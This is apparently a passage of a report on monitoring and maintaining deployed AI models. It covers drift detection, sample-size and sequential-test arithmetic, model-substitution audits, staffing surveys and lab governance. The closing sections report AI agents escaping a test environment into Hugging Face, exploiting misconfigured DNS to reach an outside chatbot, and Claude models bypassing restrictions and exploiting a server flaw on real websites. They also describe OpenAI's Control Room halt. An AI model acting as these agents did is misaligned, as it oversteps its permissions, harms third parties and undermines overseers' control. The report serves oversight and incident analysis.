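The monitor detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model's ranking accuracy for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But the monitor found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test, the kind of change that Finlayson and colleagues use to illustrate how a laboratory can disrupt a model. The effect of a new test evidently depends on how much the model relies on it.

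The result also depended on the period chosen. The researchers found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the time before, but when they used a two-week moving window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

### Alarms about changes that do no harm

In both Canadian studies, it was hard to tell whether an alarm meant that the model had got worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which they knew whether the model had got worse.

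A neural network that reads X-rays reduces each image to a list of internal numbers, here 1,024 of them. Its last layer combines these numbers into a few outputs, so many different lists give the same outputs. If an output were the sum of two numbers, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second would change the list but not the output. Badea and colleagues made changes of this kind to two released models, at three strengths each. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, so the changes couldn't have affected any prediction.

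A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six cases, while a monitor of five outputs raised none. The researchers also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and the internal monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time, compared with 52% for the output monitor. Some of the changes the internal monitor detects can't affect the predictions, so its greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily make it the better choice.

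The same study also tested whether a monitor can predict how much a model has deteriorated. The average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted the loss of probability accuracy. It predicted the loss of ranking accuracy poorly, and one of the internal measures did best there. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error it cares about before it chooses a monitor.

The two original models performed below the researchers' own minimum standard on these images. Two other types of model met a separate standard and gave the same result for the harmless changes, so the original models' weakness probably doesn't explain that result. The changes were artificial, and "harm" in this experiment means a worse score, not an injured patient.

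### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

Some tools try to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence, without waiting for outcomes. Suppose a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions, 600 with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%. It should get 570 + 280 = 850 right, or 85%. If a month later it makes 300 predictions with 95% confidence and 700 with 70%, the estimate falls to 77.5%.

Estimating a model's performance from its own confidence works if the cases get harder but the confidence still matches how often the model is right. Under concept drift, the model can be as confident as ever and wrong much more often. Missing data can also make the estimate misleading. The cancer model at the University of Pennsylvania predicted very low risks for patients who had skipped their blood tests during the pandemic, and an estimate based on those risks would have looked reassuring.

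A more elaborate method trains a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. Badea and colleagues built one that explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors between images, but they warn that a better error model might explain much more.

### How long a rise in errors takes to confirm

Labels eventually settle the question. The number of labelled cases a team needs to confirm that an error rate has risen from p₀ to p₁ is approximately:

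n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, the formula gives a sample of about 380 cases. If 20 labelled cases arrive each day, collecting them takes 19 days. If each label also arrives 30 days after the prediction, the team can't confirm the problem until seven weeks after it began. By then the model has handled 980 cases and made about 29 more errors than it would have at the 5% rate.

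The same formula helps explain why tests of a chatbot can miss a fault that users notice. In the table below, a fault affects only some requests and lowers the share of good answers to them by an invented 20 percentage points. The 0.8% and 16% shares of affected requests match the start and the worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting.

| Requests with the fault | Average score before | Average score after | Test prompts needed |
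|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80% | 79.84% | About 390,000 |
| 16% | 80% | 76.8% | About 1,000 |
| All, because the test goes only to the faulty servers | 80% | 60% | About 30 |

The last row suggests that engineers don't need an enormous benchmark if they test each group of servers separately, though they do need to guess correctly how to divide the servers. Having many groups would also mean running many tests, each of which can raise a false alarm.

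### Two false alarms a day

A team that tests 200 features every day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each test, would get two false alarms a day on average, or 730 a year. If four real faults occurred in that year and the tests caught all of them, only about one alarm in 180 would be real, and few people would still be investigating each alarm properly by the second month.

The team could make every test stricter. A false-alarm rate of 0.005% per test would give one false alarm every 100 days across all 200 features, but each test would then need a little over twice as much data to keep the same chance of detecting a real change. It may be better to test fewer features, starting with those that affect the predictions most, and to send the remaining alarms to a weekly report.

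Repeatedly testing a single measure causes the same problem. An engineer who runs a fresh test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. The sample-size formula above assumes that the engineer waits for all 380 cases and then tests once, which few people would do if patients might be at risk.

Sequential tests allow people to look as often as they like. One simple version works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 5%:

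1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each wrong prediction, multiply the score by 1.6, which is 8% ÷ 5%.
3. After each correct prediction, multiply it by 0.968, which is 92% ÷ 95%.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. If the error rate rises to 8%, an alarm takes roughly 400 cases on average, about the same as the 380 needed for the fixed test. If it jumps to 15%, the alarm comes after about 75 cases, while the fixed test still needs 380.

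A score that has run for a long time on a healthy model becomes very small, so it is slow to rise after a fault. Engineers can restart it regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The test also needs labels, so it can't shorten the 30-day delay. Badea and colleagues cite recent methods that use estimated errors instead of labels. These methods are faster, but only as reliable as the estimates.

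Factories have long used control charts, a simpler tool for repeated checks. Staff plot a daily average and investigate if it falls outside limits set from normal days. With limits at three standard deviations, chance alone causes an alarm about once a year. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applied such charts to simulated streams of 100 medical images a day for 60 days. The charts detected a change from adults' to children's chest X-rays and a change of hospital dataset. Both changes were large, so the result doesn't show how well the charts would detect a gradual one.

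### When to retrain automatically

Subasri and colleagues found that retraining a model after a monitor detected a shift worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it alone during the pandemic. Training on longer periods made the model worse, partly because it lost older patterns that still mattered.

The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports that ranking accuracy improved by 0.44. A perfect score is 1, so the old model would have had to score 0.56 or less, little better than chance. But the paper gives scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model in different groups of patients. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also seem to have chosen the retraining settings using the same 18 months in which they measured the improvement, which would make the improvement look larger.

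Automatic retraining makes the most sense when the world changes gradually, labels arrive quickly and a bad prediction does little damage. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for studying shifts in medical data, recommends scheduled retraining and trend-based alarms for gradual drift. Vela and colleagues note that hospitals and other high-risk users have tended to avoid automatic retraining because so much can go wrong.

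Retraining can happen too soon to fix a model. If labels take 30 days to arrive, a system that retrains 20 days after a sudden change has no labelled examples from after the change. The new model will have the same fault, and people may trust it more because it was trained recently.

Corrupted data is more dangerous. Consider the music streaming service from the first section, with invented figures. Normally 5% of subscribers don't listen to anything, and 30% of them cancel, compared with 3% of the others. Then a program loses the listening records of a fifth of the active subscribers and fills in zeros. Now 24% of subscribers appear not to listen, but most of them are active and have a low risk, so only 8.6% of this group cancel. A model retrained on these records learns that subscribers who don't listen have a risk of 8.6% instead of 30%.

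The new model's average predictions are right for the corrupted records, so at first this looks like an improvement. Once engineers repair the program, only people who really don't listen have zeros again. Their risk is 30%, but the model predicts 8.6% until someone retrains it on clean data, so the bad data keeps causing errors after the fault is fixed. If the system had also deleted the old model, the team couldn't roll back.

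A safer system would apply the data rules first and not train on any batch that fails them. It would then compare the new model with the old one on recent cases and on a fixed set of older ones, which should reveal any patterns the new model has lost. If the model can hurt people, someone should investigate the cause of the alarm before the new model is deployed.

### Is a hosted model still the same model?

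Customers of a hosted language model have fewer tools because they can't inspect the model or the programs around it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, they can at least choose between many companies that serve it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared such services in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, using data from late 2025. Listed prices for the same model tended to be similar, but the services varied much more in speed, the length of text they accepted and how they handled errors. Some returned the wrong error code or an empty error message, which could lead a customer's program to treat a failure as an answer. The researchers used data from their own company's service and didn't test whether the answers were equally good.

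A company can also serve a different model from the one it advertises, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting this as a two-sample problem. A customer sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a reference copy of the advertised model, collects many answers from each because answers to the same prompt vary in wording, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same model.

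*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one hosted answer for each prompt. The customer generates many answers with the reference copy, scores all of them and finds where the hosted answer ranks. If the models are the same, the hosted answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the models differ if hosted answers keep landing near one end. The test uses few prompts, and they are ordinary ones, which makes it harder for a dishonest company to recognise the test and send it to the genuine model.

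As AI agents do more work, the tools they choose may matter as much as the text they write. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and records how often the model picks each one. The paper uses these patterns to compare nine hosted models with reference copies.

Customers have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can compare its current behaviour with its earlier behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this for 189 endpoints, each of which is one company's service for one model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary a little between requests, so they compared 24-hour averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Tracking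 a model at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided the probabilities the method needs.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open models, but even per year of observation, open models seem to have changed about four times as often as closed ones. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. The method can't show what changed or whether the answers became worse. One of the 37 was probably a harmless change in how the service splits text into tokens.

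Customers can detect changes to a model even when the service hides its probabilities, by finding prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied for first place. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. With randomness set to zero, the model should always give its top choice, but tiny rounding differences break the tie differently from one request to the next, so both tokens appear. Even a slight change to the model usually makes one of them disappear. Three replies to one such prompt will all match about a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, but with five prompts, this happens on all of them only about once in a thousand times.

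The researchers followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one. This match is good evidence that the method detects real replacements, though customers who read the notice would already have known about this one.

A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to find this way. The researchers sent each endpoint 15 requests a day. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests at random, there would be only an 11% chance each day that at least one of the 15 would encounter it. They also counted only changes that lasted at least four days. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a comparison of resellers with official services, mentions a method called IRIS that checks whether a different model has been substituted in some requests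 by comparing answers with profiles of known models. It can recognise only models it has profiles for.

Customers who detect a change may still be unable to find out what it was. The team that tracked probabilities asked four companies about suspected changes in the summer of 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

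## Surveys and interviews on staffing and cost

An alarm about a model is of little use unless someone reads it, finds the cause and has permission to act. Most of the evidence on who does this work, and how long it takes, comes from surveys and interviews. Respondents describe their own organisations, so their answers may be flattering, but they cover routine work as well as disasters.

### What worried the experts at NIST's workshops

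For their NIST report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They sorted the remarks and papers into six kinds of monitoring:

| Kind of monitoring | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently across its infrastructure? |
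| Human factors | Is the output good, and is the system transparent to people? |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and standards? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? |

Most maintenance failures belong in the first two rows. A stale model is a functionality problem, and a misconfigured server is an operational one. Both the workshops and the papers gave a smaller share of attention to operational monitoring and compliance.

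Operational faults may still be common. In the earlier study of severe incidents at Microsoft's generative AI services, infrastructure and configuration faults together caused just over half. Engineers have monitored servers for decades, so the experts may have seen fewer open questions about these faults. The mix of attendees may also have mattered. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though they could choose more than one role.

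Participants complained that thorough monitoring is expensive, especially if people have to review the output, and that qualified staff are hard to hire. One warned that an organisation without enough experts could have blind spots and be overconfident. Logs are often scattered across many machines, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. Participants also lacked a plan for anomalies and disagreed or were unsure about who should be monitoring. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues don't answer these questions, count how many organisations face each barrier, or estimate the hours or money involved.

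### How engineers keep models running

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers responsible for live models in fields such as banking, advertising and driverless cars. Six described an on-call rota, in which engineers take turns being responsible for a model, usually for a week or two each. Ten mentioned a shared queue of faults, often longer than the team could clear.

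One engineer estimated that 90% of alarms needed no immediate action and could remember only one real night-time emergency in years. On another team, new members found their first shift so stressful that the team began to pair them with an experienced colleague.

The engineers preferred simple remedies. They retrained models often, kept an older or simpler model to fall back on, and wrote rules by hand to block known errors. Intervals between retrainings ranged from an hour to several months, and nobody had a scientific method for choosing them. One team started the next retraining as soon as the last one finished.

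Several engineers weren't very worried about gradual drift, because frequent retraining corrected for it. Missing or corrupted data caused them more trouble, which fits the outage counts from Google's pipeline. But frequent retraining depends on getting labels quickly. An engineer in finance waited at least two weeks for outcomes and couldn't tell how well the models were doing in the meantime. Another had spent two to three years setting up a process for people to label live data.

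Much of the work depended on what particular people knew. Engineers set the permitted range of each input by hand, and what they knew was lost when they left. They also searched for faults unsystematically, and one described poking around until the answer turned up. Shankar and colleagues distinguish their study from a 2021 study of data quality by Sambasivan and others. The earlier paper's title includes the complaint "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", which fairly summarizes why what engineers know often goes unrecorded.

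The researchers found participants through professional contacts and online groups for people who run machine learning systems, so the study was very unlikely to include an organisation with nobody in that job, such as the grocery company whose forecasts became inaccurate. Maintenance at a typical organisation is probably worse than these interviews suggest.

### Teams that build on someone else's language model

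A team that builds a product on a hosted language model has less to maintain, but it also can't inspect as much of the system. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on such products (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). These teams could collect evidence of bad answers but often couldn't use it to fix the problem. They couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, in the program that finds documents for the model to use, or in the model itself.

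Many relied on "vibe checks", trying the product and judging the answers by feel. Van der Maden and colleagues defend this as a necessary adaptation to systems whose answers vary and whose quality is hard to define. That seems right during product design, but vibe checks are a poor way to notice faults after launch. Someone who tries a few dozen prompts can easily miss a fault as rare as Anthropic's misrouting was at first.

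Large companies have similar problems. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a Microsoft study based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their systems.

Interview studies like these are small. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of turning prototypes into live products, has 13 participants, all in Europe. Such studies are good for learning what kinds of problem exist, but if six of 18 engineers have an on-call rota, it doesn't follow that a third of the industry does.

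### How many hospitals check their own models

American hospitals are an exception because a national survey asks them directly about maintenance. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their record systems in 2024. Of these, 82% had checked at least a few models for accuracy on local data, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

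Checking a few models gives no protection against faults in the rest, so the share that checks most or all of them is more informative:

| Hospitals that check most or all of their models | All, 2023 | All, 2024 | Independent, 2024 | In a hospital system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| After launch | Not asked | 58% | 38% | 62% |

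The gap between independent hospitals and members of larger systems grew between 2023 and 2024, from 22 to 35 percentage points for accuracy and from 16 to 31 for bias. Nearly all of the national improvement came from hospitals in systems. The accuracy figure for independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, but few of them use predictive models, so a drop that small could be due to chance.

Membership of a hospital system is only a rough guide to a hospital's wealth. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used financial records and found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to adopt AI and to develop their own tools. Membership still made a larger difference to adoption. One likely reason is that a system can pay for one team to serve all its hospitals. The survey question also lets hospitals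 count checks that used data from the whole system, and these checks could miss a fault at a single site.

The survey probably overstates how much monitoring takes place. Hospitals report on themselves, only about half responded in 2024, and a single check after launch counts as "evaluation or monitoring". The survey was meant for the person who knew most about each hospital's technology, yet 18% of respondents didn't know whether anyone evaluated the models after launch. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* quotes Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, as doubting that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care. His doubt is compatible with the survey results if most hospitals do something much simpler than what a regulator would call validation.

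Newer tools are also harder to check. According to Richwine and colleagues, 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share in 2024. The most common use was writing notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Like a chatbot's answers, these notes can seldom be checked against a later outcome. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News, the newsroom that produced the Scientific American article, that no standard existed for comparing the output of these tools.

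### What it costs to audit 40 models

In the same Scientific American article, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says that auditing two models took 115 hours, though the hours are counted differently in the original study. At Shah's rate, a hospital with 40 models would need 2,300 hours to audit each of them once, which is more than one full-time employee works in a year.

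*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) examined two models that identify patients who may die within about a year, so that doctors can discuss the patients' wishes with them. Rather than wait to see which patients died, the researchers asked clinicians, to whom they offered chocolates, whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years. They used the answers as labels.

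The team spent an average of 115 hours on each of three clinical settings. They audited one model in primary care and both models in each of two hospital departments, for a total of five audits in about 345 hours. About 40 of the 115 hours went to iteration, mainly rewriting code and presentation slides, so the researchers thought they could repeat the work in 75 hours per setting.

The table converts these figures into posts, assuming that a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year.

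| Basis for the estimate | Hours per audit | Hours for 40 models | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 hours for two models, as Shah described it | 57.5 | 2,300 | 1.3 |
| 345 hours for five audits | 69 | 2,760 | 1.5 |
| The same five audits repeated, in 225 hours | 45 | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Every model in a setting of its own, with no shared work | 115 | 4,600 | 2.6 |

A hospital with 40 models therefore needs between one and three people just to audit each model once a year. The estimate comes from one well-staffed university hospital, and the staffing needed elsewhere could differ a lot. Models with outcomes already in the records would take less work to audit, because nobody would have to collect clinicians' opinions. Untidy data would add work. Processing and analysing data was the largest task even at Stanford, where the team depended on employees with special access to extract some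 of the scores.

Annual audits are also slow to find faults. If faults begin at random times, the average fault will have lasted six months by the next audit. Auditing every quarter would cut this to six weeks, but at 45 hours per audit it would take four full-time posts. Each of the Stanford audits also took eight to ten months, mostly because people had other work and had to wait for each other. Audits are better at finding slow decay and errors that affect one group of patients. One of the models, for example, had flagged none of the 13 cases in which oncologists considered a Hispanic man to be at risk. A cheap automatic check every day is much more useful for finding a broken data feed.

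These figures exclude repairs and don't show how much harm the audits would prevent. Hospitals may also struggle to pay for the audits. Shah (2024) argues in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* that small technology budgets and the way regulators and insurers approve and pay for AI tools are likely to make care more expensive overall.

### Why round-the-clock cover takes eight engineers

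Some models need someone available at any hour. Google's *Being On-Call*, part of its published guidance on reliability, limits each engineer's time on call to 25%. It assumes that two people are always on duty, a main responder and a second person with other duties, such as taking calls the first misses. If N engineers share the rota, each is on duty for 2/N of the time, so the limit requires at least eight engineers. With eight engineers and week-long shifts, each is on duty one week in four.

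A team split between two distant sites can avoid night shifts, but Google recommends at least six engineers at each, or twelve in all.

An on-call rota of eight engineers takes up to a quarter of each person's time, equivalent to two full-time posts, and can cover several models. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year per engineer, the on-call time costs up to $400,000. The organisation still has to employ eight people who understand the system well enough to repair it, at a total of $1.6 million. Google can use the rest of their time for engineering projects, but a company with one model may have no other work for them.

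The guidance also limits each engineer to two incidents per 12-hour shift, the most Google found one person could handle properly, since an incident takes about six hours on average, including the written account and permanent repairs. Companies may still need extra staff in a crisis, as when the San Francisco power cut led to more requests than Waymo's remote workers could answer.

According to Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*, the overwhelming majority of Google's small internal services have no reliability engineer on call, although their developers may be. Google's *On-Call*, from a later handbook, says the need for one depends on how critical the system is and how far along its development is. Google also wants each engineer on duty at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely handle a live system lose touch with it and discover gaps in their knowledge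 only during an incident.

### Five roles

The interviews and the failures described earlier suggest that a deployed model needs people in five roles. One person can fill more than one role.

| Role | Main tasks | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Schedules checks and answers for the model | Nobody was responsible for the Dutch reoffending tool, whose formulas stayed swapped for seven years |
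| Data steward | Knows where each input comes from and what values are normal | Shankar and colleagues' engineers lost this knowledge when employees left |
| On-call engineer | Answers alarms, restores an earlier version and writes up the incident | Both Google's guidance and the interviewed engineers rely on this role |
| Domain expert | Judges whether predictions make sense and helps to supply labels | Nurses noticed the flood of sepsis alerts at Michigan |
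| Person with authority to switch off | Stops the model before anyone has found the cause | Grok kept posting for hours after xAI saw the bad answers |

Hospitals tend to divide responsibility for evaluating models among several groups. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% said that more than one person or body was accountable, and a quarter named four. The most common was a special committee for predictive AI, named by 66%, while only 41% named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. Dividing responsibility can work well if each group has a different task, but each may assume, as some of Breck and colleagues' Google teams did, that another will notice a problem. A committee that meets once a month also can't respond quickly to a broken data feed. It therefore makes sense to name one owner, even if a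 committee supervises the work.

The person who can switch a model off also needs technical help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes that intervening may mean retraining the model or changing its data pipeline, and that overseers may need new kinds of expertise. A head nurse can decide to stop an alert, but someone else has to find out why it went wrong. These steps are best kept separate, so that nobody has to wait for a diagnosis before stopping the harm.

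### What a small deployer can buy, share or do without

A small hospital with three purchased models can't hire eight engineers, and probably doesn't need to. At the Stanford rate for repeated work, auditing all three once a year would take 135 hours, or less than a month of one person's time. The rest of the maintenance depends on what the hospital can get from others.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, lists many commercial monitoring products. Some, such as New Relic's and Superwise's, cover both traditional models and generative AI, but many others, including LangSmith and Sentry's product, cover only generative AI. A hospital that wants to monitor a sepsis score should check that a product covers traditional models before buying it.

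Monitoring software still needs people to respond to its alerts. Two of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues complained that alerts from purchased data monitoring services hadn't prevented failures. One kept the measurements mainly to be able to explain a drop in performance if someone asked. One participant at NIST's workshops wanted to know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools.

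Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* describes a free framework for judging whether an AI tool is useful, fair and reliable, intended partly for hospitals that cannot effectively monitor the products they buy. Hospitals with the same model could also share audit code, which would spare them some of the hours Stanford spent on iteration, though each would still need its own data.

Small teams can also share a rota. Google says related teams commonly act as each other's backup. For example, if two organisations or departments have four engineers each, one engineer from each side can be on duty at any time, with main responsibility for their own system and as backup for the other. Each engineer still works one week in four, and two people cover each system. This works only if the engineers know enough about each other's systems to restore an earlier version.

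Night cover is the easiest thing for a small hospital to give up. Staff who work 40 hours a week are absent for the other 128, so about three quarters of randomly timed faults will begin when nobody is at work. That hardly matters for a model that lists patients to phone the next morning, but it does matter for a sepsis alert, unless the model switches itself off when its inputs fail and the nurses know that it has done so. The hospital can also leave retraining to the vendor and skip the more elaborate drift tests, which need more patients than it has.

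An organization can't sensibly run a model without an owner, someone who can switch it off, and some regular comparison of its predictions with outcomes. If it can't spare the time for these, it would probably be better off without the model.

### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents may make some of this work cheaper. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of software developers, 40.6% wanted AI to help with the first phase of responding to an incident by working out which services were affected, which recent changes might be responsible and how the problem compared with earlier ones. Anthropic lacked this kind of help during its faults of August 2025.

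The developers were much less willing to let AI carry out the repair. They didn't want it to change live systems without human oversight, and one doubted that an agent would know enough about a system's history to make the right decision. The survey measures what developers want and is little evidence of what agents can do. However, Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug that earlier reviews had missed, which is some direct evidence of ability.

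Older research is a weak guide to current staffing and cost because it predates agents that can write and test code on their own. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of Shankar and colleagues' study, draws on interviews from 2021 and 2022. The researchers had expected maintaining live models to need little human intervention, but found it manual, repetitive and dependent on teamwork.

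The Stanford audit gives a better idea of which hours agents might save. Much of the 40 hours of iteration went on code and slides, which agents can now produce quickly, and they could probably also do a good part of the data processing. They can't give a clinician's opinion of a patient, and they wouldn't have done much to shorten the months of waiting for colleagues and access to data.

Experts who spoke to KFF Health News for the Scientific American article suggested using one AI system to monitor another, with a human specialist watching both, but they all acknowledged that this would require more money. Someone would also have to maintain the second system, which would have its own prompts, settings and updates.

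The effect on the rota depends mostly on what the agent may do without approval. If it can diagnose faults but needs approval for every repair, someone still has to be available at 3 a.m., so the organisation needs the same eight engineers even if their nights are quieter. If the only repair it may make without approval is to restore a model's previous version, many of those engineers could sleep, provided that version is safe to run and someone has tested the rollback beforehand.

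## What frontier labs and the law commit to

Unlike a small hospital, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have no excuse for going without night cover. They can afford the staff, and so many other organisations build on their models that one fault can affect thousands of products at once.

Eight practices would have prevented or shortened most of the failures described so far. Each system needs a named owner, which the Dutch probation service's reoffending tool did not have. Changes need a review that catches losses of quality, and Anthropic's review of a prompt change missed one. Changes also need a gradual release, but Cloudflare sent new settings to its whole network at once. Systems in use need continuous tests good enough to tell a broken server from a working one, which Anthropic lacked in August 2025. A regular check that safeguards are running might have caught ChatGPT writing sexual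 stories for accounts registered to teenagers before journalists did. Companies need a fast way to stop a system, and xAI needed a faster one for Grok. Users noticed several of these faults before the companies did, so they need a way to report them. Published postmortems let outsiders judge whether a company has fixed the cause.

A company may promise these practices, show that it follows them, or publish nothing about them. Publishing nothing is weak evidence of neglect, since companies do plenty of routine work they never describe. But customers and regulators can't hold a company to a practice it has never mentioned.

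### OpenAI's framework and its 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and several of its commitments are relevant to maintenance. OpenAI has an incident response plan and may learn of problems through support tickets, user reports and calls from the press, among other channels. Staff look for an incident's root cause and then for a lasting fix. When OpenAI accepts the risk that remains in a model, it records the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold.

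It also decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities haven't materially changed. This rule makes sense for a report on dangerous capabilities, but it would miss most maintenance failures, which change what users receive while the model stays the same.

The framework doesn't cover reviewing changes to prompts or settings, releasing them gradually, or restoring an earlier version. OpenAI says it may hold a retrospective "if needed", but doesn't promise to publish it. An older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is clearer about who is responsible. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. However, they are responsible for decisions about dangerous capabilities, not for maintaining a particular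 product.

OpenAI published more about its operations after an incident in July 2026, when models in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes in detail. In the research stage, the model runs in isolation. Staff then use it in their work, which gives it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Finally, OpenAI releases it to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough.

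A review of this kind could have stopped the sycophantic update of April 2025 if it had included a test for sycophancy. It helps less when a company changes the system prompt or routing of a model that is already public, because neither change moves the model to another stage. Changes like these caused Anthropic's faults and, according to xAI, Grok's.

The best-known part of the new system is the halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central program that tracks every research job that uses a model. Once a monitor or a member of staff decides to stop a job, it works like this:

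1. The monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the server checks whether it still has permission.
3. The server refuses, and the model produces nothing more.

This takes up to 35 seconds because servers store permissions briefly instead of checking them at every request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) adds that if Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers. More safeguards should work this way, because customers complain at once when answers stop but rarely complain when a filter stops working.

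An incident on 20 September 2026 shows that being able to halt a job quickly may save little of the response time. An agent in a training exercise exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking the alert three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. The new system, Control Room, would have saved nearly all of that time if staff spent it working out how to stop the job, but very little if they spent it deciding whether to stop it.

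OpenAI had already promised in August that a process would halt if nobody cleared an alert within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The rule may not have covered this job yet, or someone may have cleared the alert too early. If neither happened, the rule failed within about a month of the announcement.

The company's response afterwards is better evidence, because pausing a valuable model is expensive and a company acting only for show would probably choose something cheaper. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks on internet access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in July the company had also suspended a model built for long tasks, after staff using it ran into failures that earlier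 tests had missed. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate procedures for taking down its public models. The sycophantic update gives some idea of their speed, since returning everyone to the previous version took about 24 hours. The 35 seconds for cutting off a model's output is not quite a fair comparison, because replacing a model for hundreds of millions of people is much harder. But most maintenance failures in a public chatbot call for replacing the model, since few users would want ChatGPT switched off altogether for a problem like excessive flattery.

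### A false murder tip and a forgotten set of transcripts

Anthropic's incidents of 2026 took much longer to come to light than the September incident at OpenAI, which OpenAI's monitors noticed quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

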